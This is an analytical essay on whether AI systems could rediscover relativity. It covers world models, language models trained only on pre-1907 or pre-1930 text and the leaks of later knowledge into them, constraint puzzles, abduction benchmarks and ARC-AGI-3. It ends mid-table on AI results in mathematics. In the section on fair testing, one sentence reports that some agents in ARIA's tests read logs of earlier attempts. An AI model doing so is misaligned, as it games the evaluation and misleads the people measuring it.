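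The obvious design is to give a language model both recordings and have it describe what they have in common. A current model would probably produce the right sentence, because the sentence is in its training data. But Zahavy holds that an LLM cannot go beyond existing texts, so by his argument the design would fail for a model trained without that sentence, and adding a simulator would not help. If such a model could produce the sentence with a simulator, then the obstacle was a lack of evidence and not a structural inability to form axioms.

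In his abstract, Zahavy calls "the translation of simulation into formal axioms" the critical bottleneck. His proposed remedy, better world models, provides the simulation but leaves the translation to be invented. He doesn't specify a language for the axioms, a procedure for proposing them, a way to score candidates against one another, or a rule for when to stop. He writes only that future world models should operate on "a consistent latent physics manifold rather than just pixels", meaning that their hidden variables should obey stable laws. That would make the simulations more reliable, but they would still have to be translated into axioms.

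*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, divides world models into three classes: predictors, which forecast one step; simulators, which can follow a sequence of actions over many steps while respecting the laws of their domain; and evolvers, which collect new evidence and revise their own model. Zahavy asks for a simulator, but inventing a theory sounds like the work of an evolver. Yet an evolver revises its model when its predictions keep failing, and Zahavy insists that Newton's predictions hardly failed. By his account, little would have prompted even an evolver, the most capable class in the survey, to revise Newton's theory.

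### Only the physics in the footage

The main objection to the proposal is that a simulator trained on ordinary video contains only the physics visible in that video. During the two minutes in the elevator, a clock on the floor would fall behind one on the ceiling by 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, less than a trillionth of the length of a video frame. A light beam crossing a three-metre cabin would drop by a distance several trillion times smaller than a pixel. No camera has ever filmed either effect in a room, so no amount of such footage could teach a network to reproduce them. The agent could simulate a much stronger acceleration, but that would be far outside the training range, where Kang's generators imitated the nearest training example.

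Today's video includes lectures, animations and films such as *Interstellar*, whose makers used the equations of general relativity to draw a black hole. A current world model may therefore show light bending, but only because physicists already knew that it does. A fair test would need a model trained only on film shot before November 1907, and there is little of it because cinema was then only twelve years old.

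Defenders of the proposal can answer that Einstein's imagination had the same limit. He deduced that light would bend in the imagined elevator, rather than seeing it bend, and he started from noticing that different bodies fall in the same way. A simulator would only have to show bodies falling this way, which ordinary footage already does.

This reply is good, and it even suggests part of a method. Let A and B be two situations with different descriptions, a a sequence of actions and o everything the agent then observes. The agent could search for pairs such that

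p(o | A, a) = p(o | B, a) for every a

Computer scientists call such states bisimilar, and they have programs that find them in small systems. The elevator on Earth and the one on the rocket would be such a pair, but a search would also return many uninteresting pairs, most of them bisimilar only because of what the simulator leaves out. In a video, for example, a gold coin and a well-made fake behave identically unless someone weighs or cuts them. The agent would have to recognise, as Einstein did, which equivalence was worth making into a law of nature.

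### Exact engines and real laboratories

The towers would not drift in an exact physics engine such as MuJoCo, which DeepMind maintains for robotics research. MuJoCo calculates motion from Newton's laws, stores the state of every object and gives the same result each time. It applies a single gravitational acceleration to all bodies, so an agent that read its code would find the equality of inertial and gravitational mass written into it. Balls would fall in exactly the same way in the two cabins.

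For light it would be absent. Imagine that a programmer in 1907 had added light to such an engine according to the best physics of the day, as a wave that travels in straight lines at speed c and that gravity doesn't affect. In the accelerating cabin, of width w, the beam lands lower by

½g(w/c)²

In the cabin at rest on Earth, the balls fall but the beam goes straight across. An agent could measure the difference by making the cabin large enough. It would conclude that the equivalence principle holds for falling bodies but fails for light, which would refute Einstein's principle. Einstein had to set aside what the accepted physics implied about light in a gravitational field, but an agent that trusts its simulator would have good reason to accept it.

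Only an experiment could settle the matter, which is an argument for giving AI a laboratory instead of a simulator. Chu and colleagues similarly distinguish what they call the physical world, where researchers can often check a prediction against known equations, from the scientific world, where the mechanisms are only partly known and someone has to do the experiment. Laboratory robots already choose, run and analyse experiments in chemistry and materials science. With modern instruments, one of them could come across the slowing of clocks by gravity directly. In 2010, physicists at the US standards agency NIST measured the effect between two atomic clocks whose heights differed by 33 centimetres.

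A robot that found this discrepancy would have a measured failure of the accepted theory, which Einstein lacked. It might then reach general relativity in the ordinary way, by explaining an anomaly. That would still be a discovery, but not the kind of leap Zahavy describes. A robot limited to the instruments of 1907 would not have found the discrepancy and would have been left with the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

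### Beliefs that come before the simulation

Zahavy suggests that an inventing machine may need strong prior beliefs and would be "using simulation to test those specific intuitions". The example of light in the engine shows the risk of relying on simulation, because the test would have rejected a true intuition. The suggestion about prior beliefs is more promising, and Zahavy's historical account supports it. He writes that Einstein, influenced by the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, was already convinced that no state of motion should be privileged and was looking for a way to extend relativity to acceleration.

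That conviction changes how a physicist interprets the falling observer. If acceleration is relative, an accelerating physicist must be entitled to say "I am at rest", and then needs another explanation for why objects drop to the floor. A gravitational field is that explanation. The belief gives the physicist a way to choose among all the equivalences a search might return, and a reason to extend the chosen one from falling bodies to light. Einstein had hoped to make all motion relative and the finished theory did not do so, which shows that a belief can guide a discovery without being true.

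It is hard to see how a simulator could instil this belief. Mach rejected Newton's absolute space, but any film of falling objects would fit both men's views. Einstein met Mach's idea in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883), which he read with Solovine and Habicht in the Olympia Academy.

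## Language models trained only on old texts: can they rediscover relativity?

A language model could read Mach too, and one trained only on books from Einstein's time would not have seen the textbooks that came later. Several teams have built such models. 张 reports that Demis Hassabis, at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, proposed training an LLM on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity. Hassabis sees this as a test for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

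Such a test bears on Zahavy's claim more directly than any question put to a modern chatbot, which was trained on many explanations of the equivalence principle. Telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using old-text models to study the human mind. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead strip known discoveries of their technical terms and pose them as puzzles, but a model trained on text about a discovery may still recognise it.

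### What each cutoff leaves to discover

Hassabis's test has several versions. In 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), the cutoff is 1901 and the target is special relativity. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, Hassabis used a cutoff of 1905 in May 2026 and said current systems "clearly can't" pass. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) also proposes the 1905 version and calls it a kind of scientific Turing test.

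The choice of year changes what the model has to invent. In 1904 Lorentz published, in English, equations equivalent to those of special relativity. One of them gives the time t′ for an observer moving at speed v:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and position of an event for an observer at rest in the ether. Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical aid, but Einstein took it to be the time moving clocks show. A model with a 1905 cutoff would therefore already have the equation and need only the new interpretation.

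Training a model on text up to 1911 is a poor test of the jump, because that text would already contain the equivalence principle, which Zahavy thinks LLMs cannot invent. Einstein published it in his 1907 review and again in 1911. The model would only have to do the work of 1912 to 1915, much of which Zahavy thinks a machine could do. A test of the jump itself needs training text that stops before the 1907 review.

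### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has come closest to running the test. For his project Machina Mirabilis, he trained the model GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of old text. The model has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and sample questions with answers.

Hla also trained some versions with reinforcement learning, using a scoring procedure to rate their answers. For *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he used observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher. Hla kept the version from the training step with the highest evaluation score, which tends to inflate the score.

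张, summarising a report in *Nature*, writes that Hla wanted the model to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Hla described experimental results to it and gave it the elevator thought experiment. The model occasionally produced something interesting but mostly failed. It usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

One answer came close. Asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, the model proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. Einstein had suggested something similar in 1905, but he also gave the energy of each quantum, hν, and derived a prediction from it. If an electron needs energy W to escape the metal, it leaves with at most

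K = hν − W

For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A quantum of violet light carries 3.1 electronvolts, so even dim violet light ejects electrons, with up to 0.8 electronvolts of kinetic energy. A quantum of red light carries 1.8 electronvolts, so red light ejects none, however bright it is. The model's pulses had no stated energy and no link to frequency, so they could not explain this difference.

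The idea may also have come from the training text. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as many independent pulses in the ether, meaning short, irregular waves and not quanta. A model trained on the physics of the 1890s could have applied his explanation to light. That would be a sensible guess, but it would be a choice among known explanations, which Zahavy accepts LLMs can make.

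### The models of 1913 and 1930

Talkie is the largest of these models with a detailed description from its makers. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) quote Hassabis's question about 1911, but their model cannot help answer it because they trained it on text up to the end of 1930, when relativity was already in encyclopedias. They suggest later targets, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for photocopying.

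So far Levine and colleagues have reported results on a simpler task, writing programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after the cutoff. They gave each model a few sample programs and 100 tries at each new problem. The old-text models solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to a sample. In one case, given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, the model correctly wrote the inverse function by changing a plus to a minus. It had applied the idea of an inverse to a notation absent from its training text, though it had the original function to work from.

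Luo, Shinnick and colleagues came closer to Hassabis's date with TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They mention the "AGI Einstein test" as a use for such models but don't report trying it. Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, whose training text includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Computation | Score on hard school science |
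|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | 23.9% |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | 40 billion tokens | 8 × 10²⁰ | not tested |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 35.6% |

The figures in the computation column are estimates based on the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token processed in training. TypewriterLM made about 2.6 passes through its text. By the same rule, training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10²³ operations, about 700 times as many as GPT-1900.

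Luo and colleagues measured the scores in the last column before the models were trained to follow instructions. Most of the questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than that on science questions meant for schoolchildren. The modern wording may have lowered its score a little, since its score on a different test rose from 32% to 36% when Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in older prose. Even so, nobody should expect a model at this level to find general relativity, whether or not Zahavy is right.

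### How later knowledge gets in

Old text is hard to date. Hla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, his description of a stricter version of the model, that the standard version "includes some post-1900 data". 张 doesn't specify which version gave the answer about pulses. The version matters because Planck presented his energy elements in December 1900 and Einstein presented his light quanta in 1905.

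Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that searches for phrases that don't fit the period, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They say two common causes are wrong dates in library records and modern introductions or footnotes in old books.

Luo and colleagues found that their model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced these two leaks to journal dates in library records. The recorded date can be the year a journal began, so volumes published decades later had passed the filter.

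This error is especially serious for a test on physics, because physicists publish in long-running journals. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Monthly Notices* began in 1827, and in 1916 and 1917 it printed Willem de Sitter's detailed account of general relativity, in English. A filter that dated the whole series to 1827 would let the complete theory into the training data.

Luo and colleagues also measured how often leaks showed up by testing their models on 1,744 historical events. The leakiest version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated one of the 1,168 events after its cutoff (0.1%), but only 6.2% of the events before it. Its training data could therefore include a good deal that the model cannot repeat when asked but might still draw on when prompted with the right experiment.

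Modern knowledge can also enter after the first stage of training, when developers train the base model to follow instructions. Modern LLMs are convenient teachers for this. Luo and colleagues report that Hla's training used answers written by one. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. A judge or teacher trained on 20th-century physics can pass some of that physics on through its preferences, even if it never mentions Einstein.

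TypewriterLM avoids most of this. Every answer in its instruction training uses only words from a passage printed before the cutoff, apart from a short list of grammatical words. On a test of following instructions, neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900, though the one trained on about a thousand such examples did worse than the larger talkie. Practice on mathematical problems that a computer can check might teach reasoning better, because checking the answers requires no knowledge of physics.

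### Too little text, badly copied

Developers train modern LLMs on ten trillion tokens or more. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over one trillion from before 1931, which they think would support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1907 cutoff would leave less text. They planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter version among the largest of its kind.

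The quality is poor as well. Someone has to scan each page and convert it to text, and older conversion software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained, with the same computation, on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer conversion software makes fewer errors, but it tends to insert modern facts. Conversion probably damages equations more than ordinary prose, and a physics paper with garbled equations may be nearly useless.

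Little of the training text is about physics, and most of it is in English. Harvard's library supplied nearly 98% of the tokens for TypewriterLM, while the Royal Society's scientific papers make up 0.13%. Einstein read mostly German. Eötvös published his experiments on falling bodies in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita described their calculus in French. An English-only model lacks many of the sources that Einstein and Grossmann used, so its failure to rediscover relativity would not show that it would also fail with those sources.

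### Prompts that help and judges who know the answer

Hla gave his model the elevator thought experiment, a later illustration of the equivalence principle that contains much of the idea he was looking for. According to Zahavy, LLMs cannot imagine such a scene themselves, so a model that receives it in the prompt only has to interpret it. A correct interpretation would still be impressive, because the model would have to extend the equivalence from falling bodies to light and clocks.

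Reinforcement learning on contradictions also reveals to the model that 19th-century physics is wrong, whereas no one had told Einstein that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a clue.

Judges can be too generous because they know the right answer. Newton asked in his *Opticks* (1704) whether bodies act on light at a distance and bend its rays, and whether matter and light can turn into each other. A lenient judge could credit him with predicting the bending of starlight and the equivalence of mass and energy. Worse, a model trained on old books could repeat these questions, since they are probably in its training data.

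Luo and colleagues' results show how much the marking rule can matter. Under their relaxed rule, an answer about a historical event had to add correct information to what the question contained. Under the strict rule, it also had to give the right year. One version of TypewriterLM scored 20.5% under the relaxed rule and 3.6% under the strict one for the same answers. A physical theory has no year to check, but a marker could ask for a consequence of the proposal that the prompt didn't mention. This would distinguish Einstein's light quanta from the model's pulses.

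### What a success or a failure would mean

If a text-only model produced the equivalence principle, and no later texts had leaked into its training data, that result would refute Zahavy's claim that LLMs are structurally incapable of the jump. This would be true even if the model didn't understand "falling" as people do, because the claim is about what an LLM can formulate.

Whether the model had rediscovered relativity would depend largely on who picked the answer, though. 虎嗅网's article predicts that a model with a 1901 cutoff could list dozens of ways to resolve the conflict between Newton and Maxwell, perhaps including the idea that there is no ether, but could not recognise which one deserved years of work. If researchers searched a million outputs to find the right sentence, they would have supplied that judgement themselves.

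The article also argues that a model's standard of what is reasonable comes from its training text, so it would never question absolute time. But that text would include writers who did question it. Mach called absolute time an idle metaphysical conception in 1883, and Poincaré argued in 1898 that people have no direct intuition of whether two distant events are simultaneous. *The Industrialization of Research* similarly objects that LLMs recombine ideas, while special relativity required abandoning one. Yet a program can also drop a premise and derive what follows from the rest, as Zahavy suggests for Einstein's axioms. The experiment should test whether an LLM would drop the right one.

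A failure is much harder to interpret than a success, because the model may lack the necessary mechanism or may be too small. Roughly a thousand academic physicists worked around 1900. Nearly all of them knew that objects fall at the same rate regardless of mass, and all of them had bodily experience of the physical world, but only Einstein turned that fact about falling into the equivalence principle. A model as good as a typical physicist of 1907 would therefore almost certainly fail too.

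### How to run a fair test

To test Zahavy's claim, the training text should end in October 1907 and include German and French. Whoever compiles it must date each journal volume separately and remove later introductions and notes, then check the trained model for leaks. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for the years 1831 to 1930, includes questions that a model should decline because they require information not yet available at the time. For relativity, the most revealing questions would be about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning. British astronomers observed the 1919 eclipse from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, so a model that connects Príncipe with the bending of starlight was trained on text about the result.

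The prompt could be the physicist Johannes Stark's request that led to Einstein's 1907 review. It should not mention elevators or falling men. The organisers should fix the marking scheme, which could have five levels, before they see any answers.

1. The answer points out that Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicts with special relativity.
2. It proposes a law in which gravity travels no faster than light.
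3. It treats the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as something that needs explaining.
4. It proposes that uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field are equivalent for all of physics, including light.
5. It derives a new consequence, such as the slowing of clocks by the fraction gh/c².

The model's answers could be compared with what physicists of the period wrote. Poincaré had reached the second level by 1905. In June 1907 Planck came near the third when he asked whether heat radiation, which has inertia, also has weight. He thought the most obvious answer was no, but the equivalence principle implies that it does. Judges could grade such passages alongside the model's answers without knowing who or what wrote each one.

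The number of attempts also needs a limit. The British research funding agency ARIA (2026) runs rediscovery tests in simulated worlds whose rules are hidden from the AI. In one test it reports the best of three runs in each world, while in another it gives each model 50 attempts to see how much the results vary. For a test of the jump, the model should choose one of its answers to submit, and the organisers should repeat the whole procedure many times. They should also keep the runs separate, because some of ARIA's agents looked through the logs of earlier attempts when they could.

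If talkie failed to rediscover relativity, comparing it with a model trained on modern text would help explain why. Levine and colleagues trained such a "modern twin", using the same design and amount of computation but text from today's web. If the twin was trained on text about the equivalence principle and still cannot explain it or derive anything from it, talkie is too small for its failure to count against LLMs in general.

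The other comparison is between old-text models of increasing size. If larger models improved steadily on the first three levels but never reached the fourth, Zahavy's claim that a mechanism is missing would become more plausible. His case would be stronger still if the same models could find Planck's radiation formula from the data of 1900, which doesn't require imagining a fall, and could then find the equivalence principle once they were given a simulator of falling bodies.

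## Puzzle tests that rule out the expected answer

Testing whether a model can rediscover relativity requires a large collection of old text, and someone has to judge whether its answer counts as a rediscovery. An invented puzzle avoids both problems, because its solution isn't in any book and a program can check it. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Dai Shi, Xiaoyu Li and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato used such puzzles to test whether a model can abandon its usual answer when the rules make that answer wrong.

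They divide the jump into four steps:

1. Find the default, meaning the way a model completes partial data when nothing else restricts it.
2. Add constraints that exclude the default, and see whether the model produces a correct answer instead.
3. Check whether the new structure agrees with later observations.
4. See how one jump affects the next.

The experiments cover the first two steps. For the other two, Shi and colleagues give definitions and proofs but no measurements.

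### Two standard ways to fill a gap

Suppose a table maps 1 to "odd", 2 to "even" and 3 to "odd", and each input passes through a hidden middle stage on the way to its output. The task is to say what the middle stage contains and how it connects to the inputs and outputs, so that the two steps together reproduce the table.

Many answers work. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them, singles out two, called the Kan extensions. In the left one, the middle stage is a copy of the three inputs, and the sorting into odd and even happens on the second hop. In the right one, the middle stage is a copy of the two outputs, and the sorting happens on the first hop.

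The left and right extensions both follow from the table alone. Exactly one map that respects the data goes from the left extension to any other answer, and exactly one goes from any other answer to the right extension. This makes the two extensions natural candidates for a default, but an LLM might not choose either, so Shi and colleagues measured what LLMs do separately.

### The smallest puzzle

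The simplest puzzle describes a signal pipeline with three stages, which have the made-up names NARV, QUILB and SORM. NARV has a single state and so does SORM. QUILB is the hidden stage. A step called "dax" leads from NARV into QUILB, "rell" leads from QUILB to SORM, and "fen" rearranges the states of QUILB. Three rules apply:

- Fen leaves the state where dax arrives, call it p, in its place.
- Using fen before rell makes no difference to the result, which is automatic here because SORM has only one state.
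- Using fen twice puts everything back.

If there are no further requirements, QUILB can consist of p alone, and fen does nothing. Both Kan extensions give this answer because the input and output sets have one element each.

The puzzle then requires fen to change something and limits QUILB to at most three states. Suppose fen moves a state x to a different state y. Using fen again has to restore x, so fen also moves y to x. Since p stays in place, it must be a third state, and the limit rules out any others. The only answer is one fixed state and one swapped pair, whatever names the model gives them.

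Two of those three states do not appear in the data. The solver has to infer them from what the rules require, somewhat as Le Verrier inferred Neptune.

We can also work out how likely a guess is to succeed. The instructions accept designs with up to four QUILB states. For n states there are n choices of p, and the other n − 1 states have 1, 1, 2 or 4 rearrangements that undo themselves, for n from 1 to 4. The number of possible designs is

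1×1 + 2×1 + 3×2 + 4×4 = 25

Three of them are correct, one for each choice of p among three states, so a random guess succeeds 12% of the time.

Each puzzle has two other versions. One omits the extra requirements, to find the model's default answer. The other is a matched control, which replaces those requirements with one that makes the default answer correct, such as a limit of one QUILB state. A model that ignores requirements passes the control and fails the puzzle, while a model that has only learned to avoid obvious answers fails the control.

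### Fourteen models and 259 puzzles

Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on three families of puzzles. Nine puzzles, including the one above, are chains of one or more hidden stages. Another 180 extend the chains to as many as four stages and vary the invented words. In the hardest, a random guess has about one chance in 1.6 billion of being right. Each stage has a rearrangement that restores the original order after a prime number of uses. If that number were four, the puzzle would have more than one right answer, because a simple swap restores the order after two uses and therefore also after four.

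In the remaining 70 puzzles, at least one end has several elements. The two Kan extensions then differ, and the constraints exclude both. When no constraint excluded them, the models gave the copy of the inputs in 1,755 of 4,200 answers and the copy of the outputs in 617.

These are the results on the nine original chains for six of the models:

| Model | Gave the default when free to | Passed the control | Correct under the constraints |
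|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 of 36 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 of 36 | 18 of 18 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 35 of 36 | 18 of 18 | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60 of 72 | 36 of 36 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 of 36 | 15 of 18 | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 72 | 36 of 36 | 1% |

In the main version of these puzzles, the top three models together solved 159 of 162. They clearly had the expected answer as their default and gave it up when the puzzles ruled it out.

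The paper's headline figure is that models gave the default only once in 13,300 answers under the constraints, but only 7,135 of those answers were correct. Another 3,571 were unusable, nearly all because the model reached its output limit before finishing, and 2,588 broke a rule. A model that almost never gives the default can still fail nearly every attempt. Llama 3.3 70B, which gave the single default, solved only 6 of its 560 attempts in that family.

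The requirement that fen change something also comes close to telling the model not to give the default, much like asking someone for a number other than seven. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing this with constraints that exclude the default less directly, which would better test whether a model notices the conflict itself.

Many of the failures came from the limit on output length and had little to do with reasoning ability. When the researchers raised that limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four models, the models' correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

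### Solving the puzzle is mostly deduction

The proof that QUILB has three states used only the stated rules, so a model can solve the puzzle by deduction, which Zahavy grants that LLMs can do. The results fit this reading. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answered without first writing out their reasoning, solved almost nothing. Qwen3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters but does write out its reasoning, solved nearly all of the third family. A program that tries every possibility needed at most 2.1 seconds for the smaller chains.

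Shi and colleagues reply that the puzzle's difficulty doesn't matter, because they are measuring whether a model can depart from its own default answer. That is reasonable, but they also take Zahavy's thesis to predict that a model will keep giving its default answer even when the constraints rule it out. Zahavy need not accept that reading. He claims that an LLM could not have come up with the right constraints, and a model that obeys constraints it was given is no evidence against that.

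Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit elsewhere in their paper. The puzzle supplies both the constraints and the form of the answer, a finite set with tables, whereas Einstein had to find both. It also prompts the model to start searching, and it has a known solution. They call their test Tier 1 and leave inventing constraints and new kinds of answer to a Tier 2 that does not exist yet.

In 1912 Einstein kept his default, flat space around the Sun, and gave up the equation that excluded it, so by the puzzles' measure he failed to override his default for three years. But he could not trust all his requirements, because some were false. In the puzzles every requirement is true, so a model that always obeys them gets full marks. A physicist with the same habit in 1907 would have accepted that gravity has no effect on light.

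The two unmeasured steps are closer to his situation. If the limit on QUILB rises from three states to four, a second answer becomes possible, with one extra state that fen leaves in place. Nothing in the puzzle favours either answer. Suppose researchers then find another input that enters QUILB at a fixed state, and a new output that distinguishes that state from p. Only the four-state answer fits these findings, much as the bending of starlight later favoured general relativity over Nordström's theory.

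The fourth step concerns a solver that has already committed to an answer. Shi and colleagues prove that the four-state answer cannot be continued under a different later requirement that permits only a single fixed state. The solver would have to go back and change its answer, as Einstein did in November 1915 when he returned to equations he had dropped. An experiment could show whether a model revises its earlier choice or tries to justify keeping it.

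### When the simplest answer is the right one

In these puzzles the simplest completion is always wrong. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, test the opposite skill, finding the simplest explanation that works. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, uses invented worlds whose concepts form a tree, like a classification of animals, but have made-up names such as "wumpus". They hide some of the facts about a world, list observations that the hidden facts would explain, and ask the model to supply the missing facts.

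Inferring a hidden fact such as "Amy is a cat" requires abduction, as in Peirce's bean example, while inferring a hidden rule such as "all cats are cute" requires induction.

Sun and Saparov mark each answer in three ways. It is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. The third mark is for quality:

q = (average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the intended answer)

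A hypothesis is "used" each time it appears in the proofs that derive the observations. In an example with real animals, the intended answer has three hypotheses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times, so the average is 3. Another answer keeps the first two but replaces the third with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary one about hairy cats. Its five hypotheses are used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2, so q is 2/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained gets zero.

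A model can earn the weak mark just by repeating each observation as its own explanation. For example, "Amy is cute" follows from the hypothesis that Amy is cute. Sun and Saparov found that models did this and also reversed rules, turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats".

Every model scored above 80% with one hidden fact and a tree one level deep. When there were several hidden facts, adding a second level cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, even though the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time in trees four levels deep, but rarely found the simplest explanation.

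A later version of the paper includes two stronger OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.4. Both did better than Llama 3 70B at every depth, and they often explained nearly everything in shallow trees. But their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew deeper. The paper's seven models do not include GPT-6 or any of its current rivals, so the gap may have closed since.

Even a perfect score would leave Zahavy's main claim untouched, because every correct hypothesis uses words that are already in the question.

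### ARC-AGI now includes acting

Zahavy remarked that ARC-AGI tests explanation without simulation. That was a fair description of the version he knew, in which the solver only studies finished pairs of grids. The second version has harder puzzles of the same type.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, works differently. It puts the solver into small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal, and the solver has to discover both by acting. People can solve all of the games. At the launch every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported, and the first two versions were already close to saturated. ARC Prize's *Results*, the score table of the organisation that runs the benchmark, shows how quickly this changed:

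| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Small systems also improved. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the annual competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, at 20 cents a task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%.

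Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 needed the same kind of help to score 100%. With that help, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, so it wasn't winning by trying every option.

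GPT-6 Astra's method is more relevant to Zahavy's argument than its score. The model described each game's objects and rules in a compact notation of its own and planned its moves from that description. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened in the game. This is very close to what Magnani means by manipulative abduction. It also includes, in a very small world, the translation from experience into formal rules that Zahavy calls the critical bottleneck. ARC-AGI-3 still lacks physical sensation, but the earlier cases give little reason to think sensation is essential.

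The games are much easier than physics in other respects. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals fixed. A designer also chose the rules so that a newcomer could find them, and a player with the wrong idea soon makes a move that fails. GPT-6 Astra therefore got frequent error signals, while Einstein had very few. ARC Prize is considering how a future benchmark might measure open-ended innovation.

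### What the solver still has to find

| Test | What the solver receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | data, true constraints and the form of the answer | a structure that satisfies them |
| InAbHyD | observations, the vocabulary and most of the facts | the missing facts, as economically as possible |
| ARC-AGI-3 | a world to act in | its rules and its goal |

Of these tests, ARC-AGI-3 covers the largest part of the step from experience to axioms in Einstein's diagram, but in worlds whose axioms someone already knows. InAbHyD covers a small part of that step, where the solver completes a mostly written theory. The puzzles that rule out the expected answer start after it, where the solver already has the axioms and must find what satisfies them.

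In all three, the solver learns from the question or the game that something is missing. Einstein had to decide for himself that the equal fall of all bodies needed an explanation, even though it fitted Newton's theory perfectly. A model trained only on texts from before 1907 would face that decision, but a puzzle could also require it. The designer would build a world whose stated rules predict everything correctly but treat two quantities as unrelated, even though they always agree. Since the stated rules would make no errors, the solver would have to notice the coincidence and propose a rule that explains it.

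## Mathematical results found by AI in 2026

Mathematics has many unsolved problems that nobody designed as tests, and in 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous. Zahavy holds that mathematics needs the jump as much as physics does, but that mathematicians explore formal systems instead of the physical world. His main reason for doubting LLMs, their lack of physical grounding, therefore doesn't apply. A model can't feel a fall, but it can read definitions and proofs directly and use a proof checker such as Lean to check each step immediately. If LLMs lack only grounding, they should be able to jump in mathematics.

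Whether they have done so depends on the kind of achievement.

1. A proof within accepted axioms settles a question whose terms everyone already understands, as Andrew Wiles did for Fermat's Last Theorem.
2. A counterexample is a single object that breaks a general claim. In 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which refuted a conjecture of Euler's.
3. A new concept can reorganise a field. Évariste Galois introduced groups around 1830, and algebraists turned from hunting for formulas to studying symmetries.
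4. New axioms change what anyone can prove at all. Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory (1908) are the standard case.

Mathematicians very rarely add axioms in the fourth sense. But the definition of a group is a short list of axioms, and someone had to see that the list was worth studying. A new concept is therefore the closest thing in mathematics to the equivalence principle.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | AI system | Kind |
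|---|---|---|---|
| The unit distance conjecture is false | May | internal OpenAI model | counterexample |
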